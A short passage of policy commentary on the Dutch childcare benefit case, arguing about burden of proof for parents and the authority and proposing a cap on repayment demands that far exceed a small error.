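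The same rule fits the Dutch benefit less well. Parents know what they paid and usually have the bank statements, so it is reasonable to ask them for proof. The authority should have had to prove intent or gross negligence before refusing a payment plan. But it could have proved a gap of €190 and still demanded the whole year's benefit, so that family needed a limit on how far the debt could exceed the mistake.
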